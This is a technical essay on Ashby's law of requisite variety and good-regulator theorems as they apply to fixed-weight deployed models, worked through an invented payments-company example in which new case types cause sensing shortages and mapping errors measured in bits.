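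For example, the temperature of a simplified water bath rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one degree when it is off. A reading of 37°C or more turns the heater off, and a reading of 36°C or less turns it on. The good set is 36 to 37°C, whether the heater is on or off. If the heater is on at 36°C, the water warms to 37°C and the heater turns off. The water then cools to 36°C and the heater turns on again, so "on at 36" and "off at 37" form a regulating set. "Off at 36" is in the good set but not in the regulating set, because the water will next cool to 35°C.

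The observer derives the agent's beliefs directly from the regulating set. For each state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that accompany it in that set and treats them as what the agent believes possible. When the heater is on, the observer can say that it believes the water is at 36°C, and when it is off, at 37°C.

These beliefs must also update consistently. If someone knew that the environment was in one of several states, they could use the latest action and sensor value to work out which states it might be in now. The agent's next belief must include all of those states, but it may include others, since Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget. They prove that beliefs defined in this way update consistently exactly when the dynamics never leave the set from which the beliefs were derived. Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator of an environment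 if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about that environment according to which its goal is always met.

Unlike the 1970 theorem, this one applies to every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems, because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs and goals depend partly on the observer's choices, and that an observer need not take the doorstop's beliefs seriously.

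The theorem doesn't give a separate way to check a regulator, because the regulating set has to be found before the beliefs can be derived from it. But it does show how a regulator with fixed weights can fail. A regulating set is defined for an agent and one particular environment together, so if the environment's dynamics change, the same agent may leave the good set even though it still has all its responses.

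Suppose the thermometer in the water bath starts to read one degree too high. In this framework the sensor values come from the environment, so the environment's dynamics have changed. The heater now turns off at a true temperature of 36°C and on at 35°C, and the bath settles into alternating between those two temperatures. No regulating set remains for this heater. It could still warm and cool the water as before, and raising its switching points by one degree would fix the problem. This is a mapping error, because the controller has sufficient inputs and actions but pairs them wrongly.

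The beliefs remain consistent as beliefs about the old bath. Whether an agent counts as a good regulator, judged by its own beliefs, depends on the agent and on the environment that the observer takes those beliefs to be about, which may not be the agent's actual environment. The readings also give little sign of the fault, because after one or two odd values they alternate between 36 and 37°C, as they did before.

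### Models recovered from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues use a more demanding definition of a model. Their *world model* is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in one state leads to a given next state. They prove that sufficiently capable agents must encode such estimates, and they show how to extract them.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. It is possible to get from any state to any other, the agent always sees the current state, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. The *depth* of this goal is three. Goals may also offer alternatives. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable,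 where δ is its failure rate. Its choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method for extracting P̂ resembles offering the agent a series of bets with different values of r. In each bet, the agent has to take a particular action in a particular state, say, a hundred times. Its first move commits it to betting that a certain next state will follow either at most r times or more than r times. A competent agent will choose "more than r" when r is very low and "at most r" when r is very high. If it switches at about r = 30, the transition occurs about 30% of the time. Agents that sometimes choose badly may switch too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

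For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and a maximum goal depth of 51. An agent with δ = 0.9 has almost the same limit if it can handle goals up to depth 501, so even an agent that often fails needs accurate knowledge to plan far ahead. For a transition with probability 0.001, the first agent's limit is about 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know much about rare events.

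Richens and colleagues also prove that agents with only immediate goals need no world model. If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore does not imply that a classifier that handles each input separately, such as the one in the cat door, has a world model.

They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents didn't meet the theorem's condition, because they failed some goals completely, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved with depth at roughly the rate in the formula. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

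Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only partly. For the random agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because tossing a coin between two incompatible options already gives at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds with fewer goals, but still assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same.

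The extraction uses only the agent's policy, so a frozen agent gives the same P̂ before and after the environment changes. If an agent has δ = 0.1 for all goals up to depth 501, its estimate of a transition with probability 0.5 is off by at most 0.033. If the true probability then rises to 0.6, the estimate is off by at least 0.067. An agent that still met the δ = 0.1 standard would be off by at most 0.033, so the frozen agent must now fall short of it on at least one of those goals.

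This theorem comes closer than the others to a test of when a frozen model has stopped being adequate, but it is far from a practical test. The goal the agent now fails may be an artificial bet that no user would ask for, and few real environments satisfy the assumptions. An accurate P̂ also doesn't prove that the agent acts well. If an agent keeps notes, new notes can change its policy, and therefore P̂, even though its weights stay the same.

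An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt (2024), *Robust agents learn causal world models*, deals with change more directly. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data if it keeps its *regret* (how far it falls short of the best possible result) low under a large set of distribution shifts. For optimal agents, the model is exact. A causal model includes what influences what, as well as what tends to occur together. Wet pavements and open umbrellas go together, but only a causal model shows that hosing down the pavement won't make anyone open an umbrella.

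Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals, because the same transition probabilities are usually compatible with different causal directions.

The 2024 theorem assumes a good policy under each shift. This is difficult for a frozen model to achieve, because it can switch policies only if its input or context indicates which shift has occurred. For example, if the correct label for pictures of cats changed from "cat" to "dog" overnight, no fixed rule that sees only the pictures could be right both before and after the change.

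### Which changes each theorem covers

| Result | What may vary | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | How often each state occurs, if this changes slowly and the regulator changes with it | A change in the outcome table |
| Wentworth | The later input that determines which decision to make | A change in how the first input relates to the state, or in the value of outcomes |
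| Internal model principle | The strength and timing of the signal | A signal from a different kind of generator |
| Ruffini | Nothing, since it concerns one episode of fixed length | Later episodes |
| Virgo and colleagues | The starting point, within the regulating set | A change in the environment's dynamics |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | The goal, within a given depth | A change in the transition probabilities |
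| Richens and Everitt | The environment, within the set of shifts where regret is low | Shifts outside that set |

Only Conant and Ashby comment on what happens when the frequencies drift. They write that "a time-varying model will be needed to regulate the time-varying reguland", where the reguland is the system under regulation. Whether this rules out every frozen model depends on the standard of success, and theirs is minimum entropy. In the example with three states, suppose that the first and third exchange their frequencies. Now *b* is the more common outcome, so the regulator that minimises entropy should switch from *a* to *b* in the second state. But if *a* is acceptable and *b* is not, switching would replace an acceptable outcome with an unacceptable one, so the old rule is still the best. A regulator that observes the true state and already has the best response to it does not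 need to change when the frequencies do.

Few deployed models see the true state. When the regulator must infer the state from evidence, as in Wentworth's version, how often each state occurs matters again because it affects the posterior. Label shift can therefore change the best diagnosis for the same symptoms. Covariate shift can be harmless if the model already has the right answers for the inputs that become common, but none of these theorems guarantees that it does. Richens and Everitt's theorem is the only one that covers concept drift, and it does so only if the agent already copes with that drift.

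Whether the dynamics have changed also depends on what one includes in the environment. If the environment's state includes the thermometer's condition, the thermometer's failure is part of this larger environment's dynamics. No regulating set for the old heater can then contain a state from which the failure will later occur. The heater was never a good regulator of the larger environment, even while the bath was at the right temperature. But a fixed controller can regulate a bath in both summer and winter if the environment includes the seasons and one regulating set contains both.

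## Stating what the deployed model has to regulate

A fixed heater may regulate a bath well in summer but poorly over the whole year, so anyone judging it has to specify the environment. The same is true of a deployed model. Under Ashby's law, I(D;R) has to be at least H(D) − K − log₂ m. This lower bound depends only on the job, so a team can calculate it before testing the model. The team probably should, because after seeing the results it may be tempted to leave out awkward cases.

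The running example is an invented payments company with illustrative figures. The company uses a frozen model to handle the 10,000 payments a day that its ordinary software cannot settle. For each payment, the model picks one of 12 procedures, such as refunding the customer, asking for a document, or holding the payment and telephoning the customer.

### From outcomes to a list of situations

Ashby insists on starting with the outcomes that matter and their acceptable range, because these determine what counts as a disturbance. Falling into a pond is a disturbance for a cat, which has to keep dry, but not for a fish. A target can have several parts. One of Ashby's thermostats has to keep the water between 36 and 37°C most of the time and bring it back within a minute if something displaces it by 10 degrees.

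For the payments company, an outcome is acceptable if the case gets the procedure it needs, in time for the procedure to work. A target for the average would be much weaker, because the model could meet a target of 97% while mishandling every case of a type that made up 3% of the total.

The next step is to list the situations. A situation includes anything that affects which response is right, which may include the state of the system when the disturbance arrives. Ashby mentions a railway signalman who knows there is fog but not where the trains are.

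The first list will usually be far too long, so the team then merges situations that need the same response. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) builds this step into the law by counting two states of the environment as different only if they require different behaviour from the system. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), which is about city water supplies, similarly treats some of the variety in the environment as effectively noise for a given goal.

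Suppose that after merging, the payments company has eight equally common types of case, each needing its own procedure. Each type then occurs 1,250 times a day, and H(D) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If every case gets the right procedure, the procedure identifies the type, so I(D;R) must also be 3 bits.

When a situation has several acceptable responses, there may be more than one way to merge it with others. Suppose we change Ashby's butler exercise so that the cellar holds only sherry and brandy. Mr. A will accept only sherry, Mrs. B only brandy, and Mr. C either, so Mr. C can be grouped with Mr. A or with Mrs. B. If Mr. A is the guest half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, grouping Mr. C with Mr. A gives 0.81 bits, while grouping him with Mrs. B gives 1 bit. The lower figure better measures what the job requires, at least for a butler who always serves the same guest the same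 drink. A butler who chose Mr. C's drink partly at random could manage with about 0.69 bits, because one could then infer less about the guest from the drink.

The company also has to estimate how common each type is, usually from its own records. Entropy reflects frequency but not harm. A ninth type that turned up once a day would raise H(D) by only about 0.001 bits, even if one mistake with it could ruin the company. The list therefore needs another column for how much harm a mistake with each type would do.

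Finally, the team notes which disturbances the surroundings absorb without the model's help. For example, some failed payments may go through when the customer's bank automatically retries them. The company can leave these payments off the list, or keep them on it and count the retries as buffering. If it leaves them off and also counts the retries, it subtracts the same variety twice.

### Too fine and too coarse

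The list should separate cases only where the difference affects which procedure is right. Suppose that the company's customers pay in four equally common currencies, which make no difference to the right procedure, and an analyst lists every type separately for each currency. The list now has 32 entries and an entropy of 5 bits, while a choice among 12 procedures can carry at most log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. Unless the analyst counts the 2 bits of currency as buffering, the inequality will wrongly indicate that no model could do the job. This step is easy to forget, particularly when everyone in the company already sorts cases by currency.

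Some statements of the law make this mistake easy to make. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) require an AI agent's possible outputs and its internal states each to have at least as much variety as the environment. Unless the environment's states are merged first, this is again the strong form of the law, and the bacterium with two actions is a counterexample to it.

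A list that is too coarse has the opposite effect and hides real shortages. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of giving a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it.

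A radiologist who looked through the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, whose lives may be in danger because they are untreated. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who were already being treated.

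One reason to settle the outcomes first is that they determine whether the merging rule combines these two groups. If the outcome is a correct label, both groups need the same response from the model, "pneumothorax", and the rule combines them. If the outcome is that patients who need urgent treatment get it in time, the groups need different responses and should stay separate.

A correctly merged list is enough to work out how many different responses the job requires, but it can hide failures in the model. Situations that need the same response may look quite different in the model's inputs, and the model may recognise some and miss others. A team should therefore use the merged list to count the responses required and test the model on the situations in the unmerged list.

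Software can help find the missing divisions. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images by the features the model had computed from them, then compared groups with high and low error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error group showed drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. The method was less useful on X-rays of bones and joints, where 29% of one group and 26% of the other showed metal hardware.

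### The multi-scale law

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam partly address the problem of grain by comparing the regulator with its environment at several levels of detail. They divide the regulator into components and pair each with the part of the environment it has to respond to. The regulator *matches* its environment if the state of each component leaves no uncertainty about the state of its part of the environment.

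Their simplest example has two rooms with a thermostat in each. Suppose each room needs heat half the time and each thermostat is on half the time. We measure the pair of rooms and the pair of thermostats in the same way. The measure at scale 1 is the entropy of the pair, and at scale 2 it is the mutual information between the pair's two members, which shows how far they vary together. The *multi-scale law of requisite variety* is that a regulator that matches its environment must have at least as many bits as the environment at every scale.

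| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Thermostats that switch at random, independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Thermostats on one shared switch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the rooms need heat independently, the ordinary law is enough to show that the shared switch is inadequate, since the switch has 1 bit at scale 1 and the rooms have 2. But if the rooms always need heat together, the independent thermostats pass the ordinary comparison, with 2 bits against 1. They fail only at scale 2, where they have 0 bits and the rooms have 1.

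Each row adds up to 2 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove more generally that the bits at all scales add up to the sum of the components' individual entropies. If the components' individual behaviour stays the same, a system can gain coordination only by giving up independence. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, illustrate this trade-off with the human body. Many muscle fibres must contract together to move a limb, whereas immune cells act largely on their own, so the immune system cannot catch a baseball and the muscles cannot eliminate a bacterium.

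If the system has more than two components, one splits it step by step. Each split adds a scale, and the bits at that scale are the mutual information between the two pieces it separates. The theorem holds however one does this, as long as one splits the regulator and the environment in the same way. A shortage at any scale is enough to prove a mismatch, so a team can do so without first finding the best level of detail.

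The answer is only partial because the multi-scale law, like the ordinary law, cannot show that the responses are the right ones. It also applies only after someone has decided which states of each component's environment need different responses. If an analyst has grouped treated and untreated patients into one state, no choice of scales will separate them.

### Responding often enough

The specification so far leaves out time. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) notes that people usually present the law in static form, comparing the two varieties at a given moment. Ashby's game also assumes that R finishes its move before the outcome begins to develop, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. A regulator that responds too late or too seldom can fail even if all its responses are right.

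Chin and colleagues call this a lack of temporal variety. Their extreme example is a heating system whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. They also describe a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, which leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to force it open.

We can allow for time by measuring both sides of the inequality in bits per second. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and can set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. Together these controls can transmit at most (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits per second. Experience shows that they are normally sufficient, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship must normally require no more than about 6.3 bits per second of control.

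Wang and colleagues conclude that one should check the channel before improving the decisions. If suppressing the disturbances takes more bits per second than the channel can carry, neither a better decision rule nor more powerful actions will help.

The payments model has to supply 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits a day. This averages about a third of a bit per second, which is modest for a computer, but the average doesn't show bursts in demand. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation may deal easily with one freedom-of-information request but miss its legal deadline when 1,000 arrive together. The specification should therefore include the demand in the busiest period and the time allowed for each type of case.

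### Situations that nobody has listed

All of this requires a complete list, which nobody can write for an open environment. Chin and colleagues accept that designers may not fully know the relevant variety in advance, especially in social settings, where norms and beliefs drift. Wang and colleagues note that agents can rarely assume full knowledge of the systems they work with, and that documentation goes out of date. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, expect that even a precise list of the components of a real biological or social system will be unobtainable in practice. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues find the same difficulty with medical labels, because a list is limited by its author's understanding and new treatments or diseases may make it obsolete at any time.

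This is awkward for the law because an incomplete list gives no value for H(D). A common remedy is to reserve a class for "none of the above". If a fraction u of cases falls into it, then

H(D) = h(u) + (1 − u) × H(listed) + u × H(unlisted),

where h(u) is the uncertainty about whether a case is on the list at all. The last term is unknown, but it cannot be negative, so the other two give a minimum. With the company's eight types and u = 1%, the minimum is 3.05 bits. Even if the unlisted cases were of a thousand equally common kinds, they would add only another 0.1 bits. The estimate of H(D) is therefore not very sensitive to what is missing, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1% of the company's cases is 100 a day.

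The reserved class is most useful when one response is acceptable for everything in it. It is then a merged class like any other. A cat door can stay locked for any animal it does not recognise, and the company might hold any payment that fits none of its types. But if some of these payments are frauds and others are wages due that day, holding the wages will be wrong, and the reserved class is too coarse. *Escalation*, which means the model passes a case to a person to decide, is a natural response to the whole class, although the person then has to tell the cases apart.

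An unlisted case will reach the reserved class only if it also looks unfamiliar to the model. Ashby imagines two prisoners of war whose wives both receive the message "I am well". The first prisoner could instead have written that he was slightly or seriously ill, but the second was allowed no other message, so his wife learns only that he is alive. Similarly, if a model has to put every case into one of eight types, "type 8" may mean only that the other seven fitted worse. Adding a "none of the above" option makes "type 8" more informative, but the model still can't distinguish type 8 from new cases with the same inputs.

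The size of the class is hard to estimate for the same reason. The company could have people investigate a random sample of cases using information the model doesn't receive. If an unlisted type made up one case in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time. Finding no unlisted types in such a sample is decent evidence that none is that common now, but it doesn't show that none will appear next month.

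The objection therefore limits the conclusions that the law can support, but does not make it useless. A model that lacks the information to handle the situations on the list is inadequate, whatever else may turn up, while one that handles them all is adequate only for that list on that date. Ordinary test sets have the same limitation, because they also leave out cases nobody has thought of or encountered. The company should date its list and revise it whenever an investigation finds a case that does not fit.

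### The payments company six months later

Six months after deployment, each of the eight old types makes up 11% of cases, or 1,100 a day. Four new types have appeared, each making up 3%, or 300 a day. There are still 10,000 cases a day and 12 procedures, and the model's weights have not changed.

Each new type needs one of the four procedures that the model has never used. Those procedures are available, so the company has no *response shortage* (the lack of an action that a situation needs). For three of the new types, the inputs are also good enough to tell the cases apart.

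The fourth new type looks exactly like old type 8 in the model's inputs. Suppose type 8 is a customer's first large transfer to a new payee, which needs only an automatic confirmation message. In the new type, a fraudster has talked the customer into making the transfer, so the company should hold the payment and phone the customer. The customer, device, amount and payee don't distinguish the two types. This is a *sensing shortage*, in which two situations need different responses but give the model the same inputs. Of the 1,400 cases a day that look like type 8, 300 are frauds.

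The entropy of the new environment depends on how the team describes it:

| How the team lists the cases | Entries | H(D) |
|---|---|---|
| The eight old types, with unfamiliar cases under "none of the above" | 9 | 3.16 bits |
| Every type that the model's inputs can distinguish | 11 | 3.30 bits |
| Every type that needs its own procedure | 12 | 3.41 bits |
| The same 12 types, listed separately for four currencies | 48 | 5.41 bits |

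The third row is the right one for this job. The first two count the frauds as type 8, so a team that built its list from the model's inputs would not discover the sensing shortage unless it learned about the frauds some other way, perhaps from customers' complaints. The last row exceeds the 3.58 bits that 12 procedures can carry, but only because it includes the currencies.

The job now requires 3.41 bits instead of 3, which the 12 procedures can still supply. Whether the unchanged model supplies that much depends on which procedures it chooses for the new cases.

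## Measuring how much a fixed-weight model can regulate

The payments job now requires 3.41 bits, which we need to compare with the number the frozen model supplies. The simplest way to measure a language model's variety is to count the outputs it could produce. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could produce 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token answers, a variety of 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,561 bits.

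This is more than 450 times what the payments job requires, and even a single token, which can carry 15.6 bits, would be enough. The count would fall short only if the job had more than 2¹⁵⁶¹ situations that each needed a different response, so in practice a language model almost always passes. An untrained model with random weights would also pass, because it would have the same vocabulary.

Some applications of the law to AI count variety in nearly this way. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) describes variety as the number of distinct elements and requires a stable system to have at least as much variety as its context. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the entropy of the regulator's outputs, which is better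 because it excludes outputs that never occur. But a model that picked one of the company's 12 procedures at random for each payment would still pass, because its outputs would have an entropy of 3.58 bits.

### What a model can do and what it does

Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will do in operation. They argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard has sufficient intrinsic variety, but its effective variety is insufficient if someone has configured it never to run at full power in order to save fuel. Similarly, a commander may have enough troops to stop an attack but be unable to move them into place in time.

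The payments model has 12 procedures available but has only ever used eight, so its effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. Even the variety a system uses may be unrelated to the disturbances. The entropy of the responses is the sum of I(D;R), the mutual information between disturbances and responses, and H(R|D), the variation among responses to the same disturbance. Only I(D;R) helps with regulation, so it is the better measure of how much a model can regulate.

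The difference matters in real language models. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They split the variety of the agents' written reasoning in the same way. Sometimes the reasoning stayed varied for any one input but became much the same across different inputs, which they call *template collapse*. Someone monitoring only the entropy would have thought the reasoning was healthy.

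Text has too many possible values to tabulate, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimated the mutual information between prompts and reasoning indirectly. They took a batch of prompts and calculated the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, the prompt that produced it should usually make it more probable than any other prompt does. With 64 prompts, this would happen only 1.56% of the time by chance. One of their estimates of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

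A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and a model's output can vary with the input in ways unrelated to the disturbance. If the payments model explained its decisions differently for each of the four currencies, its text would carry 2 bits about the input that don't help choose a procedure. To measure regulation, R should therefore be the action that follows from the model's output, and D should be the merged list of situations. The payments company can identify R easily because its actions are 12 procedures. For a model that gives advice in free text, someone would first have to group the answers by what they would lead a reader to do.

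### Three ways to fall short

A model that handles cases badly may have a sensing shortage, a response shortage or a mapping error, and these need different repairs.

The frauds that look like type 8 are one example of a sensing shortage. Chin and colleagues describe another, in which a bus company uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Elderly passengers seldom use the app, so a route they depend on may look the same as one that nobody needs.

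There is a mathematical limit here. Let X be everything the model receives about a case. If the response depends on the disturbance only through X, then

I(D;R) ≤ I(D;X).

By the *data-processing inequality*, processing cannot add information about the disturbance that the input did not contain. A larger model or better training on the same inputs does not remove this limit.

Chin and colleagues illustrate a response shortage with a firefighter whose hose doesn't reach from the hydrant to the burning building. As with the butler's drinks, counting the available actions won't reveal the shortage.

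A truck driver who sees ice on the road and can brake, but keeps driving at the full legal speed, makes a mapping error.

One way to tell these apart is to give a competent person exactly the inputs and list of actions that the model had. If the person chooses correctly, the model has made a mapping error. If not, one can test whether more facts or more actions would help. The person's failure doesn't prove that the inputs were insufficient, because a model may detect patterns that a person overlooks. Finding two cases with identical inputs but different right answers does prove it.

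The diagnosis also depends on where one draws the model's boundary. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path. Chin and colleagues list this as a failure of sensing, which is reasonable if the model is only the part of the system that planned the car's movements, since that part received a wrong description. If the model is the whole driving system, whose sensors had registered her, the failure looks more like a mapping error.

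### An error that the law cannot detect

The inequality can reveal some mapping errors, but it is easy to construct one that it can't. Suppose that D has four equally likely values, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that R has the same four. The outcome is

E = R − D (mod 4),

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4, so that −1 counts as 3. Only the outcome 0 is acceptable.

For any fixed response, the four disturbances lead to four different outcomes, so there is no buffering and the regulator needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The rule R = D supplies exactly 2 bits and regulates perfectly, because the outcome is always 0.

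Now suppose that the environment changes, and the outcome becomes

E = R − D + 1 (mod 4).

A frozen regulator still follows R = D, so the outcome is now always 1.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| I(D;R) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Cases with an acceptable outcome | 100% | 0% |

I(D;R) is unchanged, as it was when two rows of Ashby's first table changed places. The entropy of the outcome can't change either, because adding 1 only renames the outcomes, and entropy doesn't depend on their names. The same is true of any frozen regulator and any change that renames the outcomes one for one. The outcomes in Ashby's table became more varied after the exchange, whereas here they are all wrong but no more varied than before.

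Something like this could happen if a software update renumbered four procedures so that each number triggered the next procedure on the list. The model would keep choosing the old numbers, so its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them would all look normal. Nobody would find the fault without checking whether customers were getting what they needed.

The model still has enough variety after the change, since the rule R = D − 1 (mod 4) would regulate perfectly. But if a model gives the same response to two situations that need different ones, I(D;R) falls below what the task requires. The inequality can therefore reveal a mapping error that merges situations, but not one that only permutes the responses.

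### The payments company's shortfall

Suppose the model at the illustrative payments company handled every case correctly at release. Six months later it meets four new types of case and confuses each with a different old type. It still applies the right procedure to every old type, so it now uses four of its eight procedures for 14% of cases each and the other four for 11% each.

The type of case completely determines which procedure the model chooses, so I(D;R) equals the entropy of the procedures:

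I(D;R) = −4 × 0.14 × log₂ 0.14 − 4 × 0.11 × log₂ 0.11 = 2.99 bits.

| | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Information the job requires | 3.00 bits | 3.41 bits |
| Variety of the 12 available procedures | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits |
| I(D;R) | 3.00 bits | 2.99 bits |
| Lowest possible entropy of the outcome | 0 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Cases that fail | 0% | 12% |

The model has hardly changed by any of these measures. Someone who watched only its responses would see the same eight procedures in slightly different proportions. The 0.42-bit shortfall appears because the job now requires more, and 1,200 customers a day get the wrong procedure.

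This calculation assumes that K is zero, so a given procedure has a different result for each type of case. If the analyst instead labels every failure "mishandled", each procedure leads to that outcome for 11 of the 12 types. K becomes log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, and the lower bound disappears even though the same customers still get the wrong procedure.

The number of bits is also not a failure rate. A standard result called *Fano's inequality* gives the connection. If a fraction p of cases fails and each of the 12 types needs its own procedure, then

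h(p) + p × log₂ 11 ≥ 0.42,

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The smallest p that satisfies this is about 4.5%. So the shortfall is enough to prove that at least 4.5% of cases fail, but one has to look at the actual pairings to find that the figure is 12%. It could have been 100% with the same shortfall, if the model had also permuted its procedures.

Each of the four confusions contributes a quarter of the shortfall, about 0.105 bits. Three of them, which together cover 900 cases a day, are mapping errors, because the inputs distinguish the new types from the old ones. The fourth is the sensing shortage, where 300 frauds look exactly like type 8. If the model used its inputs as well as possible, it would supply 3.30 bits and still mishandle those 300 cases.

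### Estimating the shortfall from a sample

A real company doesn't know these proportions and has to estimate them. It can take a random sample of recent cases, have people determine the type of each, and record what the model did. The result is a table of counts, with a row for each type of case and a column for each procedure. Dividing the counts by the size of the sample gives estimated probabilities, and

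I(D;R) = Σ p(d,r) × log₂ [p(d,r) / (p(d) × p(r))],

where the sum runs over all the cells of the table that are not empty.

If the staff who label the cases saw only the model's inputs, they would label the 300 frauds as type 8, and the shortfall would seem to be 0.31 bits instead of 0.42. The sample must also be fresh, because the original test cases would contain only the eight old types, which the model still handles perfectly.

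Small samples usually inflate estimates of the mutual information between disturbances and responses. Suppose there are 12 equally common types of disturbance and a model chooses among 12 procedures at random, so the true I(D;R) is zero. In a sample of 100 cases, most of the table's 144 cells would hold one case or none, and the accidental pattern would look like a relationship. The estimate would average nearly 1 bit. With 1,000 cases, it would still average about 0.09 bits.

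For a model as consistent as the payments model, the distortion is smaller. The estimate of I(D;R) may even be slightly too low, but then the estimate of H(D) will be too low by more. On average, a random sample never overstates the shortfall H(D) − I(D;R) and usually understates it, so sampling error tends to make a model look more adequate than it is. One check is to shuffle the responses among the cases many times and recalculate the mutual information each time. The shuffled responses have no real connection with the cases, so the information that remains shows roughly how much of the original estimate could be due to chance.

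No correction can recover a type that is missing from the sample. Each of the new types makes up 3% of cases, so a sample of 100 has about an 18% chance of missing at least one of them. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 30 cases of each. If the model mishandled all 30 cases of a type, we could reasonably conclude that it handles at most about a tenth of such cases correctly.

The company should look at failures by type before it looks at mutual information, because the failures harm its customers. Mutual information still helps find the cause. If many cases fail but I(D;R) is as high as the job requires, the responses may distinguish the cases correctly but have the wrong labels. In the mod-4 example, a one-line rule that subtracted 1 from each response would fix every failure without changing the model. When I(D;R) is too low, as it is at the payments company, no such translation of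 the responses can make up for it, because the data-processing inequality applies to anything done to the model's output as well as to its input.

### What context, memory and tools can add

The payments company may not have to change the weights to raise I(D;R), since a frozen model's response also depends on its context. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses this as an update rule in which experience changes (θ, s) into (θ, s′), where θ is the model's weights and s is a state kept in the software around the model. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), the state is a short text file of skills, placed before the model's instructions to help it with material it has not seen before.

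The right addition depends on the kind of failure. A note that describes the three recognisable new types and gives their procedures could correct up to 900 of the payments company's 1,200 daily failures. A note about the frauds wouldn't show the model which of the 1,400 lookalike cases were frauds. If the note told it to hold and phone about all of them, the model would handle the 300 frauds correctly but get the other 1,100 cases wrong. To make fewer mistakes, it would need more information about each case, for example from a tool that showed whether the customer had been on the phone during the transfer. To fix a response shortage, the company would have to give the system a new action.

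The benefit of notes and past experience varies a great deal in practice. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared changing the context with changing the weights. They gave a small language model 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They presented the tasks within each environment in sequence and scored the agent's first attempts at each task before it could learn from that task.

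| What the agent could change | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, by keeping earlier attempts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points in the third row, although the weights did not change. Most of the original failures that context removed must therefore have been mapping errors, or cases where the agent lacked information that earlier attempts had uncovered. The benefit was very uneven, with the success rate rising from 15.6% to 53.2% in the laboratory but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database, where updating the weights alone did about as well. The results also depended on what the agent remembered, and with the apps it did best when it kept only successful attempts.

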